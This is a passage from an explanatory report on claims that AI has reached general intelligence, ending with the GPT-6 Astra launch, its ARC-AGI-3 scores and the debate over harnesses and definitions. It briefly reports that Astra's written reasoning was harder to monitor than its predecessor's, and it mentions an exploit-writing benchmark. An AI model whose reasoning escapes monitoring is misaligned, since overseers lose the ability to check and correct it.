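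HRM's best-known successor is the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau built on HRM. It has seven million parameters and also works by improving its answer repeatedly. According to ARC Prize, it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and her paper won first place in the foundation's 2025 paper awards. TRM did better than HRM at a quarter of the size by concentrating on refinement, which suggests that HRM's success did not depend on its particular arrangement of networks.

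TRM's weights are public too, and Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues soon used them to audit the model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025). They investigated how much of its score comes from the design, how much from extra computation during the test, and how much from knowledge specific to each puzzle. Reliance on puzzle-specific knowledge was the weakness ARC Prize had found in HRM.

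### Why outsiders examined only one of the models

Openness is the obvious explanation for the difference in reception, but Sapient's claim was also more modest and, to many researchers, more interesting. Those researchers might have ignored Integral AI's model even if they could have downloaded it.

Interest certainly mattered. ARC Prize gave popularity and novelty as its reasons for the audit. Kellogg wrote that the claims about HRM sounded like "bullshit" but that he didn't think they were, and listed what had caught his attention: 27 million parameters, 1,000 training examples and a better score than o3-mini. Integral AI offered nothing so specific to be surprised by. Its announcement on X had about 565 views when a YouTuber discussed it, according to *The Silent AGI Breakthrough?*

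Modesty is a less convincing explanation. A "transformative advancement" towards universal computation is a large claim, and ARC Prize did not mention restraint as a reason for testing it. It helped that Sapient had tied its claim to a score on a known test, which a company could also do for a much bolder claim.

Schürholt could remove HRM's hierarchy and measure the effect because the developer had published enough for outsiders to work with, as with the reproductions of DeepSeek-R1. Interest in HRM does not explain what the auditors could find out either. OpenAI's o3-preview attracted far more interest, and ARC Prize tested it at OpenAI's invitation, but François Chollet could only guess at how the model had achieved its score. ARC Prize also requires small teams' systems to be open source before it will verify them, so a closed HRM would not have qualified for the audit however popular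 it became.

The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because researchers find a model more interesting when they can download it. Two cases are too few to measure either effect. Researchers probably looked at HRM because it interested them and learned as much as they did because its code and weights were public.

Integral AI may have good reasons for secrecy, since its algorithm is probably its most valuable asset and a larger company with more computing power could quickly copy a published design. But outsiders could test the model without seeing its design. A robotics laboratory could choose a task the company had never seen, watch a robot learn it, record any accidents and measure the energy used. This would test all three of the company's conditions for that task, though showing that the model was general would take many different tasks.

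## Scholars who say general intelligence has already arrived

Some scholars have said that chatbots millions of people were already using had reached general intelligence. Anyone who doubted this could test the same models, but that did not end the argument, because much of it was about what general intelligence means.

### The 2023 essay

Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the claim in 2023 in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay for the magazine Noema. They wrote that ChatGPT, Bard, LLaMA and Claude had achieved the most important parts of AGI, although these models invented court cases and got simple sums wrong. They compared the models to the ENIAC of 1945, which people now regard as the first general-purpose electronic computer, though later machines far outdid it.

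Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, which made Bard. Norvig, a former director of research there, signed the essay as a fellow at Stanford, but a 2025 report from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) lists him under Google. Their claim reflected well on a Google product, but not everyone at the company shares it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

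Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat generality as separate from level of ability. A narrow system such as the chess computer Deep Blue does the job its engineers chose for it. The models of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, handle images as well as text, and converse in dozens of languages. They could also learn a new task from the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. For example, a user could ask for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and the model would attempt the puzzle without having been trained on it.

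In September 2026 Agüera y Arcas told Musser, "We got AGI when we started to have language." To predict the next word well, a model has to absorb grammar and a great deal about the world, even though the task sounds as narrow as playing chess. After that, people can ask it for anything they can describe. He therefore calls language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a system a much broader capacity. Musser notes that this is not true of people, who can lose their language through brain damage and still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

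Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said that the models performed competently at "pretty much any information task" that people can do, as long as it can be put into words and the results can be measured. This claim was too strong in 2023, when GPT-4 failed most of the practical questions in the GAIA benchmark. It is easier to defend without the word "competently", but then even a barely articulate model counts as AGI, which is not what most people mean by the term. They also wrote that general intelligence needs a "multidimensional scorecard" and not a yes or no, which is sensible but fits poorly with their title. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) placed the essay in a line of premature announcements going back to the 1960s.

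In the essay, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also distinguish two kinds of criticism. Some critics say that a system must be built in a certain way to count as AGI, whatever tests it passes. Others predict that a system built in the current way will fail a particular test, so a pass would prove them wrong. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig welcome the second kind of criticism but reject the first. They think passing a good test should be enough, and that critics who find a test inadequate should improve it.

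### The Nature article of 2026

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks reached a similar conclusion about much stronger models in an opinion article for *Nature*. Chen and Danks are philosophers, Belkin studies machine learning and Bergen is a linguist. They started by informally defining a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They settled on a fuller standard, "sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means doing well in them.

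They use clear cases to decide what counts as "sufficient", such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They do not require a system to be perfect, master every field, work like a human brain or surpass people. No individual person is perfect or masters every field, and Chen thinks critics who demand this of AI are confusing general intelligence with superintelligence.

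Erika Johnson, in an account published by their university, describes three tiers of evidence:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- **Expert level:** gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that the leading models meet the first two, and that few humans would meet the third.

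The conversational evidence is weak. In a Turing test in March 2025, judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Judges who find a machine more human than people are probably relying on poor clues. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus point out that a much simpler chatbot, Eugene Goostman, reportedly passed by exploiting such clues.

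The expert results are much harder to fake, but they are weaker evidence of a machine's other abilities than they would be of a person's. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to the literature on human testing, which has its own definition. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists infer a general factor from this tendency, which also means that a few good results reveal a lot about a person. A model's abilities can be far more uneven, as GPT-5's were in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had given a related warning that developers can tune a model to the kind of question an exam contains.

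Chen and colleagues argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they do and should judge machines the same way. That is reasonable, but a machine has to show a wider range of behaviour than a person does before anyone can conclude that it is intelligent.

### Errors, bodies and goals

Chen and colleagues answer many objections by asking whether people would pass the same test. They say that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that people also have false memories and biases. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objected on Daily Nous that a model can make mistakes completely different from human ones. Another commenter there added that a professor can say roughly where their knowledge ends, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

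Unpredictable errors are a bigger problem for the claim of generality than strange ones, which show only that a model is unlike a person. If errors are unpredictable, users can't tell which tasks the system will do well. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident answer anyway. Testers could repeat the experiment on newer models, so criticism based on it is the kind that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig welcome.

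Chen and colleagues reject the claim that intelligence requires a body. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and they mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, thought the comparison unfair because Hawking had a body and chose his own goals. Daniel Story argued that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent because they define general intelligence by what humans can do, then call it bias when critics include skills that involve movement.

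Story's point is good, but it affects the claim only if movement counts as a cognitive task. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out of their scales, so a model without a body can still be general by their measure. A model might also miss things that people learn from experience and seldom write down. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter gave an example in the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026). He said law professors had found that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges, because the models learn from written decisions and not from the unwritten reasons behind them. If so, the models lack depth in one profession, which is compatible with general intelligence.

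Chen and colleagues concede that language models do not form independent goals, and compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which they describe as giving accurate answers only when somebody asks. Conner replied that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them. The comparison shows that something could be intelligent without taking the initiative, but not that it could do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, since many of these include deciding what to work on next.

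### Learning, memory and creativity

Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet. He would expect it to be more compact than a person, to have read far less, and to learn and reason much better than a person would. Taken literally, this standard requires superhuman intelligence, because no person would meet it. The ARC Prize definition is a more modest version, requiring a system to learn about as efficiently as people do.

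Chen and colleagues answer that someone who takes ten years to master chess is as good a player as someone who takes one. That is true of chess once both players have learned it, but general intelligence also includes the ability to learn new games, which a slow learner is worse at. Freschi also thought the gap was too large to be a mere difference in speed, since an infant learns to speak from a tiny fraction of the data a model needs. In-context learning is a partial answer, because a trained model can pick up some new tasks from a few examples. Where it can't, Bach's objection counts against the model's generality, not just its resemblance to people.

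One reader of Leiter Reports suggested comparing the machine with a human who uses the same amount of energy and space. Like Integral AI's energy condition, this would be measurable. It would show how much energy and space the machine's abilities require, but not how many tasks it can do.

Lack of lasting memory is a related weakness. According to The Decoder, the AAAI panel's 2025 list of shortcomings included the inability to learn continuously and the lack of human-like memory for events. David Duffy, also writing on Daily Nous, compared language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory, and said such deficits do not mean a person lacks general intelligence.

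Duffy's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks intelligence requires forming new memories, but it is weaker support for a claim of human-level ability. People with severe amnesia struggle with most jobs, and they usually learned what they know before they fell ill. The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues also rules out a system that cannot store new memories.

Ben Goertzel, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that GPT-6 Astra did nothing he couldn't do on his own, though it worked faster, and that it still lacked a creative spark. By themselves, these points are a weak argument against generality. A system that could do everything Goertzel can would easily be general, though he did not say Astra could, and plenty of people never have an original scientific idea. Chen and colleagues require only competent creative work for general intelligence and regard revolutionary discoveries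 as superhuman.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues made a similar point about mathematics, saying that AI solutions to some of the problems left by Paul Erdős came mainly from searching and recombining known techniques. They were judging the proofs available in early 2026, and their judgement is a poor guide to what later models can do. Many human mathematicians also work largely by combining known techniques.

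### Whether good answers are enough

Other critics accept that the models give good answers but deny that this makes them intelligent. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that a look-up table with a stored reply for every possible conversation could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table would be larger than the visible universe, but his argument only requires that it be conceivable. He concluded that how a system produces its answers is relevant to judging whether it is intelligent, just as a shopper who knows there is a lot of fake fruit around should not trust a quick look.

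The example shows that good answers do not guarantee intelligence. Maudlin went further and said language models prove that an unintelligent system need not be so enormous, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which is what he had to show. His objection also has little to do with generality. The imaginary table can handle any topic, so if it lacks general intelligence, that is because it has no intelligence at all.

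In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objected that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. Nobody fully understands how the human mind works, but engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting tokens. Vannacci thinks this mechanism explains the models' behaviour without any appeal to intelligence, and that to establish AGI, somebody would have to show that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for what it does.

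This standard is too strict. Every program's behaviour follows from its mechanism, so it is hard to see how any computer could meet it, although Vannacci says that AGI is possible in principle. Knowing that a model predicts tokens also leaves much unexplained, such as how it solves a problem it has never seen. Bergen told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful". Agüera y Arcas rejects the contrast between prediction and intelligence. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* he argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the system is made of, according to the MIT Poggio Lab's introduction to an interview with him.

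Salvaggio objected more narrowly that engineers design language models to produce the signs people associate with thought, so treating those signs as proof of thought is circular. This is a serious problem for the Turing test, since a model trained on human writing will naturally sound human. The objection matters less for tasks with an independent check. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell apart from one that can.

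A few scholars reject the question of whether general intelligence has arrived. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that general intelligence exists even in people, according to The Decoder. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) calls human-level intelligence a "complicated grab bag of abilities" and concludes that AI has it in one sense and lacks it in another. It also criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of film robots and superintelligence. Their article would probably have met less resistance with a more modest label.

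### The AAAI survey

The best-known figure on AI researchers' views comes from the AAAI report of March 2025, in which 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% chose designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over pursuing AGI directly.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 31% answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 55% answered those on reasoning. If the AGI questions drew a share in that range, the 76% comes from about 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in the subject to answer.

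The question was about whether a research method would succeed, not whether AGI had arrived. Anyone who agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would presumably have called success likely, so the result suggests their view was unpopular among the respondents. But the wording included no definition of AGI, and respondents may have had in mind anything from a system as capable as a competent office worker to a superintelligence. Norvig contributed to the report's chapter on AGI.

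The survey is weak evidence of opinion in late 2026. Its respondents answered by March 2025, when reasoning models were new and nobody outside OpenAI could have used Astra. The phrase "current AI approaches" also covers different methods now, including longer training on reasoning and software that helps a model keep notes. A researcher who still doubts the methods of 2025 could therefore give a different answer now because they think newer methods have succeeded.

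## GPT-6 Astra: the claim and the replies of evaluators, critics, rivals and investors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to selected organisations and over the following days to paying ChatGPT users and developers, but did not release the model's weights. Greg Brockman told reporters he believed AGI had arrived, and three days later Jensen Huang of Nvidia said so without qualification. OpenAI did not adopt the claim. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test supplied the most striking evidence, praised Astra but said it was not calling the model AGI.

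### Who said what

At a press briefing on the day of the release, Brockman said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He imagined people looking back in a couple of years and asking when AGI was created, and said, "I think it might be about this model." He closed the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." The Australian magazine Information Age also quotes a more cautious remark, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era".

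Brockman was vaguer in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which Stratechery recorded before the launch. He said the model that crossed the threshold might be the previous one, Astra or the next, but "somewhere in there, I think we're going to cross most people's AGI threshold". If Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, may already have been AGI, the claim does not depend on anything new in Astra.

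Brockman did not define AGI in the interview. His interviewer suggested that it might require a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman considered it a detail whether a system stores what it learns in its weights or in written notes. He cared about whether it can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. This is a sensible view of memory, since a colleague's memory is useful wherever in the brain it is stored. But his criterion does not specify how many kinds of work the system must be able to do, or how well.

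OpenAI's release post, *GPT-6 Astra*, is much drier. It reports benchmark scores and describes office work, programming and science, and its main text does not call the model AGI. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, a notice on OpenAI's developer forum, calls Astra "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", which compares it with other models, not with people. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI was not officially calling Astra AGI, although the company's president personally thought "we're there".

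Other reporters treated Brockman's statement as the company's, understandably, since he co-founded OpenAI and was speaking at its official briefing. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company said Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, wrote that OpenAI had declared the AGI era. A company finding would have needed a definition and evidence that OpenAI was prepared to defend, but OpenAI got much of the publicity of an AGI announcement without one.

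Only days earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on the Sources podcast, though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or at least close. Asked what a declaration of AGI would signify, he said it did not matter. Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, agreed that AGI was a marketing term but told Information Age that it was "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to achieve AGI to go on raising money. OpenAI was worth more than $852 billion and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

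Huang posted his statement on X on Sunday 6 September. *Jensen Huang Declares "AGI Has Arrived"* (Duprey, 2026) describes the post as a response to the news that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's flagship chips. Huang put the number of chips at 100,000, after deleting an earlier version that said 300,000, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that another 400,000 were on the way.

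Huang had said much the same in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, and Fortune quoted him in its headline, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). His definition of AGI then was the ability to create a company worth $1 billion. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, and thought an AI could run such a company, but not Nvidia. On Nvidia's earnings call in late August, eleven days before he announced that AGI had arrived, he told investors that "for many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI" (TechRadar, *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter*). TechSpot reports that he also described AGI as a senseless milestone on that call.

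The September post did not mention the billion-dollar company, so Huang had not shown that Astra met the only definition he had offered. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build one in theory, but that "it's a hypothetical" until one person with a model, or an agent on its own, has done so.

Huang has a commercial interest in the claim. If Astra is AGI, the first AGI was trained on Nvidia's chips, and every company that wants its own has a reason to buy more of them. OpenAI has also designed its own chip, called Jalapeño. Brockman told Stratechery that Nvidia remains OpenAI's preferred partner, but Huang may still have been glad to remind people that Astra was trained on Nvidia's hardware. According to Roytburg, the head of a cryptocurrency company wrote on X that Huang was the "most credible referee". Huang knows a great deal about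 what developers do with his chips, but because he sells them to OpenAI, he is not an impartial judge of its model.

### The two ARC-AGI-3 scores

The best evidence for the claim came from ARC Prize, which tested Astra on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 and published two sets of results on launch day. It ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model uses before it acts.

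| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |

In the Standard harness, Astra had only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter preserved its private reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In both setups, more thinking usually lowered the cost of the test because Astra needed fewer moves. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game for 55 games.

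Astra used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found that it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. In one game, its notes recorded the level, the direction a central hub faced and the lengths of the moving parts, and matched each operation to the control that performed it. This is more than lucky guessing and close to what the test's designers wanted to see.

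Constantin argued that the high score came from the harness, not the model. Her best evidence is a run with the Provider Adapter in which ARC Prize switched reasoning off. Astra still scored 96.7%, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. She also criticised the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which had appeared in her own publication too. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the two models were not tested in the same way. OpenAI still prints the two figures side by side, with a footnote about Astra's harness.

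With the Standard harness for both models, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement that the harness cannot explain. The harness also cannot fully explain Astra's 99.9%, because the same two memory settings had raised Sol to only 38.3% on the public games, although the sets of games differ and the two scores are not strictly comparable.

One argument for the Standard harness is that a test must treat all models alike in order to rank them. Anyone can also read the notes a model keeps in that harness, whereas outsiders cannot read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. And managing one's own notes is arguably part of the skill. Astra lost more than a third of its score in this test when it had to rely on notes, although Brockman had said it did not matter whether a system remembers through its weights or through a notepad.

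On the other hand, human players can remember their reasoning between moves, and OpenAI's customers get the memory functions when they use the model. The functions also save money and time. Constantin reports that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both setups, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.66 times as fast.

The Standard score is fairer for ranking models, but the adapter score is fairer for judging an AGI claim, which is about what a complete system can do, as long as it isn't compared with another model's Standard score. Even a ranking by Standard scores was incomplete on launch day. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT-6 Astra* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's main competition, did not yet have a published result.

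A perfect score with the right software was not new either. In August, Nvidia had reported 100% on all 25 public games with its own system, as Franzen recalled. Astra's score is much better evidence because it came from hidden games, while Nvidia's was self-reported and on public ones. But Huang's company already had its 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 when he told investors that AGI was a senseless milestone.

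OpenAI revised five of its published metrics after the launch, according to Constantin. The ARC-AGI-3 score was probably one of them. Franzen, who had seen the launch materials in advance, reported it as 98.6%, and OpenAI's post now lists 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both figures, 98.6% for the maximum-effort run and 99.9% for the high-effort run. OpenAI says it reports the best score at any effort level, so the higher figure follows its rule. The revision makes no real difference to the argument about AGI.

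Brockman posted on launch day that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", meaning that it could no longer separate the best models. ARC Prize called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI", a statement that Information Age quotes. The foundation declined the label even though it had some reason to be generous. A dramatic result draws attention to its test, and OpenAI's release post carries a warm endorsement from the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt.

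Its caution is consistent with its definition of AGI, which covers every skill that people can learn. ARC-AGI-3 covers only one family of small games and measures efficiency in moves. The score does not count the data and computing power that OpenAI used to train Astra. Astra meets François Chollet's older criterion only if people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for Astra.

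### Breadth on other tests

A week after the release, the AGI Society, which runs the field's main conference and journal, compared Astra's published results with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. Some of these are closer to thought experiments than benchmarks. In the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. To pass the Lovelace Test, a system must produce something its designers cannot explain by how they built it. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid to do. The society also included robotics, driving, scientific discovery and the "Levels of AGI" scales.

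For some of the tests, including Turing's and the Lovelace Test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It concluded that Astra's results covered several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had directly tested the model on others. It also warned against crediting Astra with other systems' work. OpenAI had just announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, but a stronger, unreleased model had produced the proof, which Astra had only formalised and checked.

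Astra's breadth looks less impressive in OpenAI's own table than in the ARC result. Selected figures are below, with Anthropic's best released model at the time for comparison.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a command line) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
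| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | Not given | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

On the combined index, Astra scored 0.3 points above its predecessor and 4.5 points below Fable 5.1. The index is a crude measure of generality, and its makers chose the tests and weights. But anyone who calls Astra AGI because it does well at many different things has to explain why Fable 5.1 would not be AGI too. Brockman could answer that the index does not measure what he values most, the ability to operate a computer as a person does. His claim would then be about one particular, very useful skill.

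The hacking results show how much a score can depend on material the model has already seen. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Older flaws may have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The newer flaws may have been harder, and Astra's lead over Sol was large on both tests. Still, 39% is probably the better guide to how well Astra can exploit a flaw it has not seen.

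Most outsiders cannot repeat these hacking tests through hosted access, because OpenAI ran them without its production safeguards and the released version refuses to build working exploits. OpenAI also ran many of the other tests in its research environment, where outputs can differ slightly from those of ChatGPT. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that outside evaluators were still complaining about opaque testing a month after the release, and that they thought Astra's records relied on heavy prompt optimisation. That criticism does not fit the ARC-AGI-3 result well, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and the memory settings contain no hints about the games, but it is harder to dismiss for tests that only OpenAI ran.

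### Marcus and the ten tasks

Gary Marcus, who had objected to the "Sparks" paper and to the presentation of o3, was unusually complimentary about Astra. He called it "pretty impressive" and accepted reports that it was a genuine advance (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus 2026). He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and he felt vindicated because Astra seemed to build them. He therefore had a reason to want ARC Prize's description of how Astra played to be right, and his reputation as a sceptic also gave him a reason to deny that it was AGI.

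He thought the key question was how robust the new ability was. He did not consider success on ARC-AGI proof of AGI, and he expected Astra to do best where a program can check the answer and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended real-world tasks. He regretted that OpenAI had disclosed so little about how the system works, since this made it harder to predict what Astra could not do. OpenAI's finding that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's also worried him. He called all of this very tentative.

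Marcus also complained about access. "Enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not," he wrote, and he predicted that the first excitement would fade, as it had with earlier models. OpenAI's release post partly supports him. It quotes praise from people at several companies that had tried Astra early, including the legal software firm Harvey, the coding company Cognition and the trading firm Jane Street. But Marcus overlooks ARC Prize, which also had early access, published the lower score beside the higher one and refused to call the model AGI.

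The imbalance lasted only days, after which anyone with a paid account, including Marcus, could ask Astra their own questions. With o3, outsiders had waited four months and then received a different model. But OpenAI held its briefing and Brockman made his claim before most sceptics could try the model. Early opinions reach far more people than later corrections, so even a few days of selective access can shape how the public sees a model.

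Marcus hoped to see Astra attempt ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, had set on 30 December 2024. In his reply to Huang he returned to these tasks, according to the AGI Society, and he asked whether Huang did not have a financial incentive to declare AGI, as Roytburg reports. The tasks, which an AI has until the end of 2027 to complete, are roughly these:

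1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and explain its plot and characters without making anything up.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without invented facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
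6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms.
10. Convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

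Marcus and Brundage proposed that success at eight or more of the tasks would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus wrote on launch day that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any. Astra had at least made progress on two. ARC-AGI-3 is a simple version of the fourth task, with games much smaller than commercial video games. For the tenth, Astra had formalised the Navier–Stokes proof, which is one hard example, but the task requires formalising "arbitrary" proofs.

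The list is public and older than the model, so neither side can adjust it to fit the result. But several items depend on subjective judgement. People disagree every year about which screenplay deserves the Oscar, and a sceptic could always judge that a book falls short of Pulitzer quality.

The bar is also far above ordinary human ability. A Physics Forums user, gleem, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, counts four tasks that one might expect of ordinary adults, two that need experts and four that push the limits of the most proficient people. On that count an ordinary adult passes four and almost nobody passes eight. Roytburg presents the list to make the "well-educated adult" definition of AGI concrete, but most well-educated adults would fall short of eight. A system that did eight of the ten would have an excellent claim to be general, but failing would be much weaker evidence against such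 a claim, because a system that failed could still match most people.

Walsh told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities, and was confident that someone would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that it could not. He gave no examples. Such failures would be strong evidence against a claim to match every human ability, but Brockman had not claimed that much, and a model could fail a child's puzzle and still do most adult work. Walsh made a stronger point about ARC-AGI-3, which he said measures adaptability to new problems, one specific part of intelligence. He added that the "general" in AGI probably means no single test will ever be enough.

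### Does Astra meet OpenAI's own definition?

The OpenAI charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, objected to this definition in Information Age. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, laws and institutions, and leaves out care, responsibility and ethical judgement. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans, at what, and with which tools.

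Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, because there was no stable definition or measurement to judge it by. By the same reasoning, nobody could confidently claim or deny that it was. But OpenAI is in a weaker position to use this argument, because it wrote the definition in its charter and has had eight years to say what it means.

Some of Astra's scores do concern paid work. It more than doubled Sol's result on AutomationBench. On Agents' Last Exam, which covers computer work in various professions, it scored 59.3%, up from 53.6%. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary software, it scored 72.6% to Sol's 65.7%, and took about 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75 for Sol. Information Age quotes Brockman as saying that Astra works through spreadsheets and web pages "often at superhuman speed". But these figures compare Astra with another model, whereas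 the charter's standard is a comparison with people. Whether a 41% success rate is superhuman or poor depends on whether skilled workers manage, say, 30% or 90% on the same tasks.

The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy, which a success rate does not measure. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, finds the models "astounding" but does not think they are AGI. He told Roytburg that he had asked GPT-5.6 to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and that it did so but he had to supervise it for three hours. One task with Astra's predecessor is little evidence about Astra, but a model that needed that much supervision would not meet the charter's definition, however many tasks it finished.

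The charter's wording does not exclude physical work either. Nursing, building, cooking and driving are economically valuable, and a model that works through a screen cannot do them by itself. Supporters of the claim could reply that OpenAI must have meant work done on computers. That definition would be easier to meet, but someone would still have to compare Astra with the people who do that work.

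OpenAI's published results therefore do not show that Astra meets the company's own definition. Brockman's claim is easier to defend under a lower standard, such as the "Competent" level in Google DeepMind's scales, but neither he nor OpenAI has made that argument.

### What rivals said and did

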